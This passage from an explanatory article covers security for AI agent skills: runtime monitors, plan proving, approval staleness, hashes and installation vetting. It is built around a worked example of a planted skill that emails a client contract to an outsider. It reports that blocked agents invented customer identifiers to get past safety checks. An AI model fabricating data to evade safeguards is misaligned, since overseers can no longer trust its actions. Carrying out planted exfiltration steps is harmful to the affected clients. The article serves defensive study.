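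The earlier rule that a log entry must eventually follow every payment fails the second condition, because the entry can still come later. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else before delivering, but it can't force delivery, because the seller can stop. A deadline helps if it is measured in the agent's steps, because the monitor can halt the agent before it takes too many. A deadline in minutes doesn't help, because time keeps passing after the agent is halted.

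Plan checks are stronger than single-action checks when a rule requires a later step. He et al. tested agents under a rule that they must read a file back after writing it. A guard that judges single actions can't ensure that the agent ever reads the file back. Soteria, their plan-proving system, checks before execution that every successful path includes that step.

Enforceable rules also combine well, unlike skills. Two monitors running together enforce both policies, so a company can add a rule about payments without revising its rule about contracts. The combined rules may still leave the agent with nothing useful it is allowed to do. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author identified, and an office agent may have many, including email, chat and shared folders.

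### Why nobody can predict every run

A check made in advance has to consider every possible run of the procedure. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always do this correctly for arbitrary programs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) connects the problem to predicting whether a program will ever finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever email the contract. For any program Q that sends no email, we could write a new program that runs Q and then emails the contract. The new program would send the email only if Q finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

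A monitor avoids the problem because it only has to recognise the email when it is the next step, not predict whether that step will ever come.

An advance check can still use a conservative rule, such as accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, though this would also reject harmless programs that take longer. Office procedures are usually short, so the rule should wrongly reject a smaller share of them than of software in general. Skills written in prose pose a greater difficulty because a language model chooses the tool calls later, so the file doesn't define the possible runs.

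Hamlen and colleagues also proved that a monitor can enforce anything an advance check can, provided both have the same information, because the monitor can perform the same analysis when the program loads. In practice the information usually differs. For example, a reviewer at teaching time may have the recording, while the monitor has the recipient's address. Advance checks also don't slow the program down, and they find problems before it runs. A monitor may have to reverse half-finished work, which is impossible once an email has been sent.

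Another method is to change the program or what it can access, without judging whether it is harmful. In one of the paper's examples, administrators want to hide the existence of a secret file. No monitor can enforce that policy exactly, but a rewriter can alter every program to omit the file from its directory listings. A platform could do something similar for expenses by giving the agent the receipts and the project code but not the contract that contains the code. Nobody would then need to work out whether the procedure leaks the contract. This works only if the honest version of the task doesn't need the contract.

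### When the approval is out of date

An employee might approve a skill on Monday and run it on Wednesday, after its author changed it on Tuesday. Security researchers call the gap between approval and use "time of check to time of use". The skill's inputs can also change during that gap, for example when someone edits a contact list, and so can its environment, as when the employee installs another skill.

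The gap also exists within a single run. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it hadn't changed. This is a count of opportunities, not of successful attacks. *Mind the Gap* tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o:

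- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that judged pairs of tools from their descriptions caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable reference sequences, and 14 per cent of those the agent planned itself.
- Merging the two calls into one operation cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. Merging calls worked best, but an approval given in March can't be merged with a run in April, so the agent or platform has to check again just before use. Plans can also go out of date. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of ten open-source browser agents in which web pages could change between an agent's plan and its action.

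Changes to the skill file itself are the easiest to detect. A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one character produces a different code. Li and colleagues recommend tying a user's approval to the hash of the installed version. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a lockfile, which lists the version and hash of every installed skill so that the installer can detect tampering. Jiang and colleagues advise users to stay on a chosen version instead of updating automatically, and to keep monitoring the skill after its first review.

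A hash covers only the files in the package. If a skill tells the agent to use the company's contact list, the list can change without changing the hash. A hash also can't distinguish a corrected spelling from a new recipient, so each small edit needs a new review. *Per-Component Skill Identity* (Liu, Wu and Li, 2026) proposes a fingerprint that measures how similar two skills are, part by part. On a benchmark of 906 skills, it recognised 93 per cent of the generated injections as altered copies of a registered skill, and it usually identified which part had changed. That could save reviewers time on updates. It would reveal little about new skills, since only 3 of 44 malicious skills found in public resembled any harmless one.

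### Rules applied during the run

With AgentSpec, a company writes rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For the expense procedure, a rule could trigger when the agent tries to send an email, check whether the address is on the approved list, and block the email if it isn't. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household agents, and that each rule takes milliseconds to evaluate.

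AgentSpec did less well when He and colleagues compared it with their own system. In airline customer service, it cut total rule violations across four models from 93 to 50. On file and document tasks, violations rose with two of the four models. The requirement to read a file back may explain part of this, because a rule that reacts to single actions can't guarantee that a later step happens.

ProbGuard tries to warn of a violation before it happens. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one situation to another, then calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe one. Suppose that agents with a contract open go on to write to an outsider 30 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of those messages go to unapproved addresses. The chance of a violation is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent, and the system warns if that exceeds a chosen threshold. In driving simulations, ProbGuard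 gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of tasks. But this kind of warning would be weakest for newly taught procedures, which have no past runs to learn from.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task correctly. In one study of customer-service tasks, a safeguard stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* discusses this as the "verifier tax" and gives the finding its lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of two open-weight models. Safeguards don't always reduce task completion. In He and colleagues' airline tests,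 Claude Opus 4.6 completed 56 per cent of tasks within the rules with AgentSpec and 52 per cent without it.

### The case for vetting at installation

Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that people can't supervise agents one action at a time. If an agent asks for approval before every email, payment and deletion, a busy user will soon approve everything without reading it. Suppose 40 colleagues use the same honest skill for their monthly expenses, and each run involves three irreversible actions. They would have to answer 120 approval requests a month, whereas a reviewer could examine the skill once.

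Metere would therefore treat every skill as untrusted code until somebody verifies it. The user must approve each irreversible action of an unverified skill. Once a trusted reviewer has vouched for the skill's declared powers, the agent may use them without asking but must still ask about any others. Skills that also pass adversarial tests get extra checks while they run. A further level requires a formal proof, which Metere calls aspirational.

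This is a sensible way to ration attention, and it can be quite precise because a declared power can name its target. For example, a skill might have permission to send data only to the finance system. An email to a stranger would then prompt a question even if the reviewer had misjudged the instructor. But if the procedure has to write to different clients, the reviewer must either grant a broad permission, which also covers the harmful email, or accept more questions. Metere, whose company Enclawed develops a system of this kind, sketches a test of the scheme but doesn't show that the scheme reduces careless approvals.

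Reviewing every skill also delays its use. Zep admits new procedures automatically by default, so a new one can help on the next run. *Learning by Doing* points out that some procedures run rarely, so waiting for more evidence could leave the agent without one for a long time. Zep lowers a bad skill's rank when it later fails, but that doesn't help against a harmful procedure that always completes its task. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, argues that a system that creates and shares skills automatically must also audit those operations automatically.

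Whether a human should approve a skill depends mostly on how much damage it could do. Let p be the share of submitted skills that are harmful, c the share of those that a reviewer catches, and W the cost of a review, including the delay. Reviewing is worthwhile if a harmful skill would do more than W/(pc) in damage. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 0.16 per cent of skills in public registries were confirmed malicious. With that value for p, a c of one half and a W of $20, the break-even point is $25,000. A skill that can pay invoices or email clients could easily do more damage than that, while one that reformats tables probably couldn't. The value of c is a guess, but the calculation supports Zep's option for customers to require human approval only for skills that use powerful tools.

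### The case for judging the path the agent takes

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that safety is a property of the sequence of skills an agent uses in a particular task. Two skills that are unrelated in one task may be connected in the next. For example, the file names that an indexing skill produces may become the items that a reporting skill sends out. Auditing each skill can show what it does by itself, but not whether the agent will later treat its output as a target, an endorsement or permission.

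*SkillScope* (2026) makes a similar point about "task-conditioned over-privilege", where a skill can do more than the current task requires. A skill that can open contracts may need to do so for one expense report but not another, so a permission granted at installation will be too broad for some requests.

This approach also avoids restricting users because of combinations they never use. By the earlier estimate from Wang and colleagues' audit, a user with 20 randomly chosen skills would have about eight risky pairs. Blocking all of them would remove many useful combinations to prevent harm that might never occur.

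However, we can't be certain which steps an agent will take until it takes them. SCR-Bench records harm after it has happened in a simulated environment, which is a good way to measure risk, but a defence has to act before the last step. It can check a plan or pause the agent before each irreversible action.

### The case for proving the plan and enforcing it

He and colleagues do both. The proof covers steps that the agent hasn't reached yet. The plan also gives a blocked agent another way to finish the task, so the agent is less likely to look for another unsafe route. The monitor deals with an agent that ignores its plan, and it prevented most of the violations in their experiments.

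This position has the best experimental support of the three, because He and colleagues measured completed work as well as blocked actions. Its weakness is that it depends on written rules, and a proof can't make up for a rule the company forgot to write. Installation checks are still useful for limiting what an agent can do where no rule exists.

### The expense procedure from recording to run

Suppose a dishonest employee records himself filing expenses, and the recording includes an email that sends a client's contract to an outside address. The software has the exact address at this point, but the model that writes the skill may replace it with "the project's usual contact" because recipients differ between projects. A check during drafting could therefore use details that are missing from the finished skill. The software could keep the original address with the skill for reviewers. It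 could also ask the employee who the recipient is and why an expense report needs the contract, which would put his answer on record even if he lied.

A colleague then installs the skill. She can read its text and find out who wrote it, and the platform can compare the skill's powers with those of her other skills. None of these checks reveals where the contract will go. The platform can still let the skill submit forms to the finance system and require it to ask before emailing anyone outside the company. It can also record the hash of the version she approved.

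In April she asks the agent to file her expenses for a visit to one client. Her request now identifies the project, and a plan-level check can reject any plan that emails the contract without first looking up the recipient in the company's list of approved contacts. The check can also flag that she mentioned neither a contract nor an email. If the address is in a file that the agent hasn't opened yet, the plan will include the lookup but not its result.

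During the run, the agent opens the file and finds the address. The monitor can now compare the actual recipient and attachment with the company's rule, and this is the last chance to stop the email. The monitor can apply the rule without judging anyone's motives, but it needs an accurate list. If nobody has removed a former adviser from the list, an email to that adviser will still go out.

Afterwards, the company can use the trace to find which skill led to the email, withdraw that skill and contact everyone else who ran it. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. The trace may show that the agent sent the contract because of an instruction in the skill, but that doesn't mean anyone had authorised the skill's author to share it.

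If the dishonest employee runs the skill himself, he will approve the email, so protection depends on the agent's refusal and on recipient rules he can't edit.
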